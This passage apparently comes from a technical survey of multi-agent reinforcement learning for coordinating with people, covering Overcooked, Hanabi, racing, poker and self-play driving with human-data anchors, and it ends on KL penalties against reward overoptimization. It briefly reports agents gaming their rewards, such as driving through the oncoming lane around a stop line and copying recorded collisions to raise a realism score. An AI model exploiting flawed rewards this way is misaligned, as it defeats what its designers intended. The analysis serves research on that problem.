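Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, introduced this version and explained why a partner's mistakes matter more than an opponent's. In the competitive example, an agent that prepares for its opponent's best reply expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent errs. In the cooperative example, the agent aims for a joint reward of 8, but its partner errs and both get 1, the worst possible result.

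The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and used half of the data to train a clone, a model that imitates human play. They trained one agent with this clone and others by self-play or in a population of agents. They then paired every agent with a second clone, trained on the other half of the data. The agents trained without a clone struggled to match a plain imitation of human play, while the agent trained with the first clone did much better.

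In a study with 60 people, the agent trained with the clone did better than the other two agents in three kitchens and about as well as the better one in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation, probably because people adapted to the agents. For example, a self-play agent always delivered soup by the same route, even when someone stood in the way, and people learned to move aside. The clone could not learn during a game, so tests with it overstated how much an inflexible partner hurts performance.

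Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. The clone behaved more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with it may have helped simply by exposing the agent being trained to more situations. They thought this unlikely, partly because agents trained in a population also did badly. But they acknowledged that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance without human data.

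### Fictitious co-play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested a method that provides such a range. They call it fictitious co-play, after fictitious self-play, and it works as follows:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point.
2. Keep three frozen copies of each agent: one from before training, one from the point where it earned about half its final reward, and one from the end.
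3. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from these 96 copies. Only the new agent learns.

The separate runs supply different conventions, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise around a counter. The early copies stand in for less skilled partners. Because none of the partners learn, the new agent has to adapt to them. Its network has a memory, so it can adjust to a partner during a game. The extra copies require no additional training, but the method still needs 33 training runs of a billion steps each.

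Strouse and colleagues varied the pool of training partners and counted the soups delivered per game with three kinds of unfamiliar partner. Some pools also included networks of different sizes, with and without memory.

| Training pool | With a clone of human play | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies per agent (fictitious co-play) | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
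| Three copies per agent, varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Finished agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Finished agents only, varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

The last two columns favour fictitious co-play, because its training pool and both groups of test partners included untrained agents. The clone is a fairer test. With it, an agent trained on 32 finished partners delivered 4.7 soups, while one trained on three copies from each of four runs delivered 8.4. Variety in skill therefore mattered more than the number of separate runs. Increasing the number of runs beyond 32 brought little benefit.

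The researchers then recruited 114 people online, each of whom played 20 one-minute games with different agents. People delivered significantly more soups with the fictitious co-play agent than with agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a human clone. They also preferred it to each of the others, though the preference over the agent trained with the clone was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). In kitchens with two pots, people and the fictitious co-play agent used both about equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

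The early copies probably helped because people moved much less than the finished agents did. An agent that has trained with partners that stand still or wander has learned to walk around a person who is reading the screen. A pool built without human data supplied the missing situations, which supports the explanation that Carroll and colleagues thought unlikely.

However, the comparison with human data was somewhat unfair. The clone used for training learned from half of 25 recorded games, or about 50 minutes of play at the speed of the online study. Carroll and colleagues had trained their clone on about three times as much data. The result shows that a large artificial pool can beat a single clone trained on very little data, but a better human model might have reversed that result.

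The agent seems to have learned something from training with even that clone that the score did not measure. People clearly preferred it to the agent trained in a population, though they delivered about as many soups with each.

### Teammates in Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) used a population to train agents for Capture the Flag, a game with both teammates and opponents. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. A player can "tag" an opponent with a beam, which sends the opponent back to base and makes them drop any flag they carry. The team with the most captures after five minutes wins.

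The researchers trained 30 agents at the same time, without human data. The program drew each agent's teammates and opponents from the population, favouring those of similar skill, and regularly replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones. Unlike AlphaStar's league, the population had no exploiters. Every game used a newly generated map, so agents could not rely on habits that suited only one layout.

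In a tournament with 40 people, a team of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a team of two people. In a separate test, two professional game testers who could talk to each other played repeatedly against one fixed pair of agents. After twelve hours of practice, the testers won 25% of games and drew 6.3%. The agents held up fairly well against people who were looking for weaknesses, though a trained exploiter might have found more.

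In a survey described by DeepMind (2019), the participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human participants. According to PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games*, nobody knew which players were machines, and most of the teammates people preferred were machines.

These ratings are encouraging, but people may simply like a teammate who helps them win. The agents hit their targets 80% of the time, compared with 48% for people, and reacted about twice as fast. Carroll and colleagues also warn that agents in such games may succeed through individual ability rather than coordination. A team of one person and one agent had only a 5% chance of beating two agents, which shows how much each player's own skill counted. Comparing the agents with human teammates of equal skill would show whether people rated the agents well for their coordination or for their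 individual skill.

### Hanabi and the meaning of a hint

Cooperation is harder in Hanabi, the card game from the first section, because players can give only a limited number of hints. A hint names a colour or a number, but experienced players read more into it, such as "play this card now". A few wrong plays end the game, so players have little chance to learn by trial and error what a partner's hints mean. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that learning agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero when they played together.

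Other-Play removes some private codes by changing how partners see the game during training. Suppose two players choose from ten levers without communicating and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. A self-play agent settles on one of the nine at random, so two agents from separate runs match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Other-Play randomly relabels the nine identical levers for one partner during training. The agent can no longer coordinate on a particular one of the nine, so it learns to choose the tenth and scores 0.9 with any partner who reasons the same way.

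In Hanabi, Other-Play relabels the colours, so the partner may see red as blue, and a code in which "red" means "your newest card is playable" stops working. Agents can still use a code in which a hint of any colour means "play your newest card", but another training run could give the same hint the opposite meaning. This helps explain why Other-Play agents still lost several points when they played with partners they had not trained with.

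Off-belief learning goes further and controls how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. At level 1, the agent treats those actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, so a hint about red cards tells it only which cards are red. It then chooses the best play from that point on. At level 2, the agent assumes that its partner has been playing the level 1 policy and draws conclusions from the partner's choice of hint, and each further level builds on the one before. Separate training runs tend to agree because every run starts each level from the same fixed assumption, which leaves little room for private codes. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), which included levels 1, 2 and 4 in games with people, describes level 1 as an approximation of play based only on information from the game itself.

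Neither method shows an agent which conventions people use. An agent that takes hints literally will miss instructions that any experienced player would recognise, and its own literal hints may mislead experienced players.

*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that the best average for rule-based agents playing with people is 15 out of 25, while pairs of people on the website Hanab.live average 17. The best learning agents score almost 25 with copies of themselves. The human average may be somewhat unreliable because, as *The Hanabi Challenge* notes, people online often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach. This habit would also distort a clone trained on those games.

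*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu et al., 2021) compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules that follow common human conventions, as partners for people. Teams scored about the same with either agent, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. A team's score may not reflect how much work the person does to make sense of the partner. Like the Other-Play agent, SmartBot did not learn from recorded games. Its human knowledge came from the programmer who wrote its rules.

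Hu and colleagues used human records throughout training in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022). They first improved a clone of human play with a search that penalised departures from it, as piKL does. They then trained an agent to play well with the improved clone, with a penalty that kept the agent's own play humanlike. A second penalised search refined its moves during games. When teamed with a varied group of people, this agent outscored human experts. In repeated games with experts, it also did better than an agent trained as a plain best response to a clone. As in Diplomacy, human data helped more when the designers also corrected the clone's mistakes.

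Tests with people are slow and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević and colleagues built the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025). They trained stand-ins for human players on a large collection of Hanabi games and keep them on their own server so that nobody can train against them. Other researchers receive only 3,079 of the games. This setup makes comparisons fair and easy to run, but in Overcooked, tests with a clone exaggerated the advantage of the agent trained on human data. A high score with the stand-ins therefore justifies testing an agent with people but can't replace that test.

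### Racing alongside people

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman et al., 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent for a realistic car-racing game. Sophy practised many racing situations against a mix of opponents, including earlier agents and the game's built-in drivers. Racing drivers compete but also want to avoid crashes, so Sophy's reward penalised collisions, with an extra penalty for hitting a car from behind. A team of Sophy cars lost to four of the world's best players in July 2021 and won the rematch that October.

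The penalties were necessary because a driver can gain places by pushing others off the track, and a pool of equally ruthless drivers would not discourage this. The rules of sportsmanship are also vague, so the designers had to decide what counted as unfair. Designers of road-driving agents face the same problem. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* reports that one such agent, GIGAFLOW, needed nine individually tuned reward terms.

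Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied league training to real drones that fly at up to 22 metres per second. A single agent learned in simulated four-drone races, in a league without exploiters. In 75% of cases, its opponents came from about 55 saved copies of itself, with newer copies more likely to be chosen. Otherwise they came from a fixed set of 20 policies. Four of these had learned to fly alone as fast as possible and ignored other drones. The other 16 were copies of four agents that had learned together, saved at different stages of their training.

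The four agents that learned together are a physical example of the convention problem. They almost never hit one another, because each had settled on its own line through the course. When each raced against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average. The fastest solo policies did worse, with four identical copies colliding at the first gate 85% of the time.

Flying alone or with up to seven copies of itself, the league agent crashed 23% of the time on average, compared with 78% for the solo policies. In a large simulated tournament, its average lap was only 0.03 seconds slower than the solo policies' average, and it completed more of its races than an agent trained only against its own past copies. However, the tournament included solo and jointly trained policies, and the league agent had practised against both kinds.

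Geles and colleagues then raced the agent against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss national champion. "Completion" is the share of the race a pilot finished before crashing.

| Race | Number of races or flights | Average completion, agent | Average completion, Schaepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 13 for the agent, 10 for Schaepper | 100% | 100% |
| One agent against Schaepper | 5 | 100% | 53% |
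| Three agents against Schaepper | 4 | 92% | 58% |

An agent and Schaepper made contact in mid-air once in these nine races, and the agents finished ahead of him in nearly all of them. The agents received exact positions from a motion-capture system, while he flew by the view from his drone's camera.

The agents flew safely by this measure, but Schaepper often crashed when racing them. He never crashed when flying alone, yet on average he completed little more than half of each race against the agents. He said that falling behind early forces a pilot to take more risks, and that the tight group of drones made it hard to plan an overtaking move. Geles and colleagues contrast his risk-taking with the agents' steady safety margins, but an agent can avoid collisions and still make a shared space harder for a person to use. The study did not include races against other expert pilots, so it cannot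 show whether Schaepper would have crashed as often when chasing people. Because he was usually behind, the races also gave little evidence of how the agents react to a person in front of them.

The researchers credit self-play for the safe behaviour, which they say arose "without explicit safety constraints". The league mattered, but the reward also penalised every collision and flying too close to another drone. Lowering the proximity penalty made the agents faster and more likely to crash. In the simulated tournament, the solo policies won the largest share of races despite their many crashes, so rewarding only wins could have favoured reckless flying even with the same league.

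### Learning to exploit a varied pool

In poker, an equilibrium policy does not adapt to a weak opponent's particular mistakes. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained an agent to find and exploit those mistakes. Its opponent pool combined a league of its strongest past copies, a wider collection of past copies, and hand-written players with common human flaws, such as betting too aggressively or too cautiously. The agent also received a full record of its earlier hands against the same opponent.

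The researchers tested the agent in Kuhn and Leduc, two very small versions of poker. Against the flawed players from its training pool, it won about 1.0 big blind (the standard betting unit) per hand in Leduc, compared with 0.5 for an agent trained only in a league. In Kuhn, the figures were 0.38 and 0.03. When the researchers hid the record of earlier hands, the agent's winnings roughly halved. It also exploited flawed players it had not met in training, while staying close to equilibrium results against strong ones.

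The training setup is much like that of fictitious co-play, with past copies, weak players, and a memory of what the other player has done. An agent that notices how the other player behaves earns more by helping a slow partner in Overcooked and by bluffing a cautious opponent in poker. Training with a wide range of people, or good imitations of them, therefore makes an agent better at responding to people, and the reward determines whether those people benefit. Murgoci and colleagues did not test the agent with people. The hand-written players never adapt, and people's flaws may be less consistent than theirs.

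### When a pool covers human behaviour

Strouse and colleagues paid participants ten cents for every dish, so people and agents had the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows how an agent can fail when its human partner has a different goal. In one Overcooked kitchen, tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, so every self-play agent learns to make onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may collect only tomatoes. An agent trained by fictitious co-play then spoils that person's soup, because no partner in its training pool planned to use only tomatoes.

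More training runs would not help, since each run maximises the same reward. An untrained copy may pick up a tomato by chance, but it will not keep making tomato soup. The researchers instead train some partners with different hidden rewards, such as a bonus for using tomatoes. The pool can then include partners that act like people who do not simply maximise the score, provided the designer thinks of their preferences in advance.

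Conventions that earn about the same reward are easier to find automatically. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) presents CoMeDi, which trains each new partner to do well with itself and badly with the partners already in the pool. A partner could meet the second goal by recognising a stranger and refusing to cooperate, as some exploiters did in the coin-collecting game. CoMeDi therefore also makes partners practise continuing from situations reached with a stranger. In an Overcooked study with people, an agent trained on this pool was the only one to score significantly above the average for games with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). The convention found by plain self-play worked well in only half of the situations where conventions differed, so people's habits varied enough for other conventions to matter.

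These results suggest that an artificial pool can replace human data when three conditions hold. People must pursue roughly the goal that the reward measures. They must differ mainly in ways that training can vary, such as skill, speed or a choice between equally good routes. The agent must also have time to recognise its partner's habits before a mistake does much harm. Overcooked with paid participants meets all three conditions. Hanabi does not meet the last one, and it also depends on conventions that people have built up together.

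A designer can check a pool against a small set of human records. Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents predicted people's actions in Overcooked poorly, while agents cloned from human play predicted them fairly well. If no member of a pool assigns reasonable probabilities to what people do, the pool probably contains only variants of machine behaviour. It may still teach useful flexibility, as the untrained partners in fictitious co-play did, but the designer has no reason to expect it to cover people's plans.

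The same human records can also improve the pool. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model on simulated agents to generate many kinds of partner, then adjusts it with a limited amount of human data. Strouse and colleagues also suggest combining a varied pool with human clones, and cite earlier work in which training with several clones rather than one made agents more robust. Simulated partners cover a range of skills and unusual situations that a few recorded games would miss, while the human records add plans that self-play would never discover.

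## Human anchors in driving

Drivers have their own destinations, but they must share conventions about which side to keep to, who goes first at a junction and how much room to leave. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that self-play has succeeded mostly in variants of zero-sum games, whereas driving is probably general-sum and involves many agents. Driving also has no official score, so the designer has to write the reward. An agent rewarded only for reaching its destination without a crash could drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, as *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* notes. It could also learn to leave gaps that are safe only because the other cars are copies of itself and react as it does.

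### Conventions written into the reward

One answer is to add the missing conventions to the reward by hand. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) does this in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. Each simulated world holds up to 150 road users, and one network controls them all, from lorries to pedestrians. The reward favours reaching the goal, staying in the centre of the lane and pointing along it. It penalises collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and abrupt acceleration.

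The training program gives these terms different random weights for each agent. Each agent receives its own weights as an input but cannot see the other agents' weights. Some agents therefore drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The program also stretches and flips the maps and varies the vehicles' size and handling. As in fictitious co-play, each agent must handle many kinds of partner, but here a single network controls all of them.

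Training covered 1.6 billion km of simulated driving in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The policy used no human driving data and beat the previous best results on three benchmarks. In one benchmark built from recorded traffic, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five of these collisions to be both avoidable and its fault. When the policy drove every vehicle, with the weights set for safety, it averaged over 3 million km between incidents. For reference, the researchers cite an average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for people in the United States, but the policy drove only among copies of itself.

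They call the reward, which has nine tuned terms, "minimalistic", but *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* describes this kind of design as labour-intensive and brittle. Eugene Vinitsky co-wrote both papers.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes an attempt to build a similar system and shows how such a reward can fail. The researchers used eight reward terms and a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy their agent. Their two agents scored 29 and 30 out of 100 on a standard set of routes, against 93 for GIGAFLOW. Their networks were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and trained on much less driving, so the reward was not the only possible cause of the low scores.

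Some failures, however, come from the reward. It penalised crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers examined, the agent went around the line through the oncoming lane.

The reward also had no term for giving way, and the researchers had not yet found a general rule for deciding whether a car had yielded. In 63 test scenes, one car approached a junction on the main road and another on a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. Hiding the line from the agents changed who yielded in only one scene. The copies had a workable way to decide who went first, but it barely depended on the line that human drivers rely on.

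### Human-regularised PPO

Human data can supply such conventions without a separate reward term for each one. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) rewarded agents only for reaching their goal and removed them from the scene if they crashed or left the road. They anchored self-play to a fixed clone of human behaviour, as in Diplodocus.

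The human data came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which has about 500,000 nine-second recordings of traffic for training. Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained the clone on 200 of them, or 30 minutes of driving. They combined it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. The loss was

L = (1 − λ) · L_PPO + λ · D_KL(τ ‖ π).

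They tested the agents in 10,000 new scenes. One vehicle followed the policy and all the others repeated their recorded movements.

| Agent | Reached its goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 44.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| Self-play without an anchor | 67.4% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 76.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% |
| Anchored agent trained with replayed drivers | 72.7% | 11.4% | 11.9% |

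Among recorded people, the anchor nearly halved the collision rate, from about 27% to 14.7%. Among copies of itself, the unanchored agent collided 8.9% of the time, and the anchored agent 6.4%. Replacing the copies with recorded people therefore added 18 percentage points for the unanchored agent but only 8 for the anchored one. This difference would be expected if the anchor brings the agent's conventions closer to people's.

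The anchored agents also avoided some of their anchor's mistakes. The researchers had to reconstruct the drivers' actions from noisy position data, and replaying those actions took vehicles off the road more than 12% of the time. The anchored agents left the road only 2% to 4% of the time. But a collision rate of 14.7% is very high. The slow simulator also limited training to 140 million steps.

### SPACeR's larger anchor

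*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) replaced the small clone with a much larger model trained on the full Waymo dataset. The model predicts which of 200 short movements each road user will make next, much as a language model predicts the next word. Its input covers the whole scene, while the agent observes only what is within 50 metres.

SPACeR uses the model τ in two ways. It adds α ln τ(a) to the agent's reward for each action *a*, and it penalises the divergence D_KL(π ‖ τ) with weight β. The two terms are related, because

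D_KL(π ‖ τ) = −H(π) − Σ π(a) ln τ(a).

The added reward covers only the second part and leaves out the entropy H(π), so on its own it favours always choosing the most common human action. Suppose 60% of drivers pass an obstacle on the left and 40% on the right. An agent that always goes left receives an average reward of ln 0.6 = −0.51, while one that copies the human mixture receives −0.67. Minimising the divergence favours the human mixture instead, because its divergence is 0, compared with 0.51 for always going left.

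The experiments support this analysis. Chang and colleagues used the realism score of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which compares an agent's speeds, distances from other road users and positions on the road with those of recorded drivers. An agent trained only on the task scored 0.70. An agent trained with the likelihood reward and a goal reward scored 0.69, and one trained with the divergence penalty and a goal reward scored 0.73.

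In the main comparison, SPACeR scored 0.741, self-play without an anchor 0.710, and the researchers' version of human-regularised PPO 0.716. SPACeR and human-regularised PPO differed in the kind of anchor, the anchor's inputs and the extra reward, so the result does not show that SPACeR's higher score came from a larger anchor. Within SPACeR, the anchor's quality made little difference. A weak reference model that scored 0.636 still produced an agent that scored 0.732.

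The best reference model scored 0.766, higher than SPACeR, but SPACeR's agents collided and left the road less often. They also had about one fiftieth as many parameters and ran roughly ten times as fast. Speed matters because Chang and colleagues want to use the agents as simulated traffic to test other driving programs.

### Spiced self-play step by step

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, by Cornelisse, Vinitsky and five co-authors, returned to a small anchor in June 2026 and asked how much human data it needs. Their method, "spiced self-play", works as follows:

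1. Choose a sample of scenes, such as 200 for 30 minutes of data. From each, take the path of the Waymo car that made the recording, which an expert was driving by hand.
2. For every tenth of a second, calculate how far the car moved forwards and sideways and how much it turned. These are the actions to imitate.
3. Train a network to predict the actions from what the car could observe, using the loss −ln τ(a | o), where *o* is the observation. Then freeze this network as the anchor.
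4. Start a new network from random weights and let it control every road user in a scene, up to 32 at once. Each receives +1 for reaching its goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road.
5. At every update, compare the new network's action probabilities with the anchor's in the situations it has just encountered, and penalise the difference.

The loss is

L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ · E_o[ D_KL( τ(· | o) ‖ π_θ(· | o) ) ], with λ = 0.075.

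Here θ stands for the weights of the new network, and E_o is the average over observations from its own driving. The anchor comes first in the divergence, the reverse of SPACeR's order. The agent can reach situations that no recorded driver met, so the anchor's predictions of what a person would do are sometimes extrapolations.

The agent trained for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

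### Collisions with replayed traffic

The researchers tested the agents in 10,000 held-out scenes, again with replayed traffic. They counted a collision as the agent's fault if the agent was moving towards a road user in front of it. The table compares spiced self-play with SMART, an imitation model of the kind SPACeR uses as its anchor. The score is the share of scenes in which the agent reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road.

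| Method | Human driving data | Score | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without an anchor | None | 0.967 | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 0.941 | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.968 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.973 | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 0.976 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
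| SMART | 30 minutes | 0.379 | 17.9% | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| SMART | 52 days (full dataset) | 0.654 | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of data, the anchor cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half the rate of the imitation model trained on the full dataset. The overall score hardly changed, because the anchored agent left the road more often.

The anchor also slowed the agent down, raising its average time to reach the goal from 38 steps to 64. Training discounted future reward by 1% per step, so a goal reached after 38 steps was worth 0.68 at the start of the scene, and one reached after 64 steps was worth 0.53. People do not usually drive to arrive as early as possible, and the anchor partly offset the reward's incentive to do so. The agent's average error relative to the recorded driver fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres along the direction of travel, and from 2.4 to 1.3 metres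 sideways.

Slower driving probably explains much of the drop in severe collisions. The researchers estimated how much each at-fault collision changed the agent's velocity, a common indicator of injury risk. The change exceeded 15 mph in 23.3% of the unanchored agent's collisions and 2.0% of the anchored agent's. The 2.0% represents only one or two collisions, compared with several dozen for the unanchored agent, so the drop is large but the exact percentage is uncertain.

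### Resemblance and safe coordination

Thirty minutes of data also raised the realism score from 0.680 to 0.725, and more data did not raise it further. SMART, trained on the full dataset, scored 0.755 but had more than twice the at-fault collision rate of the 30-minute agent. An agent can resemble human drivers more closely overall and still coordinate with them less safely, because it can match typical speeds and distances for most of a scene and then make one error that causes a crash.

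The realism score is also an imperfect measure of resemblance to human driving. Chang and colleagues describe a scene in which the recorded driver turned into a car park and their agent drove straight on without leaving the road. The agent received a low map score even though its choice was reasonable. When sensor errors make recorded vehicles appear to collide, an agent can score higher by repeating the collision.

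The spiced agents far outperformed their own anchors. With replayed traffic, the 30-minute clone scored 0.371 and the agent trained with it scored 0.968. A clone that drives alone can make a small error that puts it in an unfamiliar position, and then make a larger error. The self-play agent learns from its reward how to recover. The anchor only has to make human habits, such as a normal speed, more attractive than the alternatives. The researchers say they do not yet understand exactly how this correction works or how much it depends on the anchor's quality.

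### How much human data an anchor needs

With ten minutes of data, at-fault collisions fell from 2.1% to 1.4%, but total collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9%, so the rate of collisions that were not the agent's fault rose from 0.6% to 2.5%. Replayed drivers cannot brake in response to the agent, so they may hit it if it slows down where the recorded driver did not. A poor anchor could make such slowing more common, and the ten-minute clone predicted only 23% of the recorded action values exactly, compared with 36% for the 30-minute clone.

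Beyond 30 minutes, at-fault collisions stayed between 0.6% and 0.8%, although total collisions kept falling. The researchers report their best trained policies, and repeated training runs could change the order of such close results. The evidence supports a threshold of about half an hour for this dataset and this measure. City driving with different customs, or rare situations such as an approaching ambulance, might need far more.

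The agents also used human data beyond the 30 minutes of demonstrations. Self-play took its road layouts, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, or 125 hours of traffic. With the same 30-minute anchor, increasing the number of training scenes from ten to 50,000 cut the at-fault rate from 14% to 0.7%. This information is easier to collect than good demonstrations, but it still comes from real traffic.

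### Harder scenes and drivers who react

The researchers selected the 200 scenes in which the Waymo car's path crossed other paths most often. They ran the agents both with replayed traffic and with simple rule-based drivers that slow down to keep a safe gap. The table shows at-fault collision rates, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5 points.

| Method | Human driving data | With replayed people | With rule-based drivers |
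|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without an anchor | None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| SMART | 52 days | 2.7% | – |

The spiced agents kept roughly the same lead over unanchored self-play, but their advantage over SMART in at-fault collisions almost disappeared, although the researchers write that the margins stayed the same. The spiced agents still completed far more scenes than SMART, but they had trained specifically to come within two metres of the recorded driver's final position, while SMART had trained to predict movement.

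The anchor also helped less when the other drivers reacted. With three hours of data, the difference from unanchored self-play could easily be due to chance. However, these drivers were rule-based rather than human, so human habits give an agent no particular advantage with them.

Replayed human drivers have human habits but cannot respond to the agent. If the agent creeps forward to signal that it wants to merge, the replayed drivers continue as recorded. Agents trained directly with replayed traffic had at-fault rates of 0.2% to 0.3% when tested with replayed drivers, but 0.8% to 1.2% among copies of themselves. A very low rate with replayed drivers may therefore partly reflect how well an agent has adapted to traffic that never reacts.

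None of these studies tested an anchored agent on a road or with people who could respond to it. The 2026 experiments also did not include GIGAFLOW. Their unanchored agent was rewarded only for reaching a goal safely, so the experiments do not show whether 30 minutes of human data works better than nine tuned reward terms. A fair comparison would train an agent with each method for the same number of steps and test both agents with people in a driving simulator.

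### Work published since June 2026

No one appears to have published an independent replication of spiced self-play by early October 2026. Sisask and colleagues suggest combining self-play with human data to teach behaviour that is hard to specify, such as giving way, but they have not tested this. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains agents from images instead of exact positions and reports that their driving transfers to real-world observations after some adaptation. This result is a step towards use in real cars, but the paper does not test whether an anchor makes an agent easier for people to drive with.

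*TerraZero* (2026), which uses self-play without human demonstrations, argues that the penalty in human-regularised PPO ties agents to recorded behaviour and keeps them from exploring freely. Off-road driving rose from 0.6% to 1.4% with the 30-minute anchor, which is consistent with some restriction of this kind. But the spiced agents completed more than twice as many scenes as the 30-minute clone they were anchored to, so at this anchor strength the penalty left considerable room to improve on human data.

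## What a penalty for leaving human behaviour can and cannot prevent

The freedom that lets an anchored agent improve on human data also lets it act on errors in its estimates of reward. A game's final result is exact, but the agent has to estimate how each action will affect it, and a neural network's estimates are sometimes badly wrong. A language model's reward usually comes from a network too, one trained to predict which answers people prefer. In both cases, an agent that searches hard for the highest estimate tends to find actions whose estimates are too high, an example of Goodhart's law. An anchor gives some protection because people seldom take the odd actions on which the largest errors are likely. It protects less against long series of small deviations, bad conduct that people also engage in, and situations that the human data never covered.

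### Rare actions that the agent overrates

When the other players' policies are fixed, the penalised agent's best policy is π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ), as the section on search showed. If the agent overrates one action by ε, that action's odds are multiplied by exp(ε/λ). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the anchor as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. On this view, an overrated action has false evidence in its favour, and a smaller λ gives that evidence more weight.

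Suppose people take a certain action once in a million decisions. All the available actions are equally good, but the agent overestimates this action's value by 1, the full range of rewards in Diplomacy.

| λ | Factor by which the error multiplies the odds | Probability that the agent takes the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

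Halving λ squares the factor, so a designer who gradually relaxes the penalty may get little warning before the agent's behaviour changes. The action reaches even odds when the error is about λ ln(1/τ(a)), which is 13.8λ for a one-in-a-million order. That is an error of 0.041 at Cicero's λ of 0.003, and 0.0014 at the λ of 0.0001 that Diplodocus used after the first turn. Diplodocus had another safeguard because it chose only among orders that its proposal network suggested, which would rarely include such an unlikely order.

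Even λ = 0.1 may be too weak if the action is dangerous. A probability of 2.2% is about 22,000 times the human rate, and an agent that faced the same choice 50 times would probably take the action at least once. Keeping the probability below one in 100,000 requires a λ of at least 0.43. But an anchor that strong prevents most improvement. If people chose one action 60 times as often as another, no difference in value between 0 and 1 could make the agent favour the less common one. The formula also treats a real discovery like an error of the same size, so a penalty that blocks overrated moves also blocks excellent moves that people have overlooked.

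### What each direction of the divergence punishes

The formula above comes from penalising D_KL(π ‖ τ), as piKL does, whereas tree search in effect penalises D_KL(τ ‖ π). The table gives both divergences in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Agent's behaviour | D_KL(π ‖ τ) | D_KL(τ ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a one-in-a-million action 1% of the time | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Takes a one-in-a-million action 50% of the time | 6.2 | 0.69 |
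| Takes a one-in-a-million action 99% of the time | 13.6 | 4.6 |
| Takes an action once in a million times that people take half the time | 0.69 | 6.2 |

D_KL(π ‖ τ) mainly penalizes an agent for taking actions that people rarely take, while D_KL(τ ‖ π) mainly penalizes it for abandoning actions that people often take. The first is infinite if the agent ever takes an action to which the anchor gives zero probability, and the second is infinite if the agent never takes an action that people sometimes take.

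The difference matters a great deal for the overrated action. With D_KL(τ ‖ π) as the penalty, the best policy is

π(a) = λ τ(a) / (α − u(a)),

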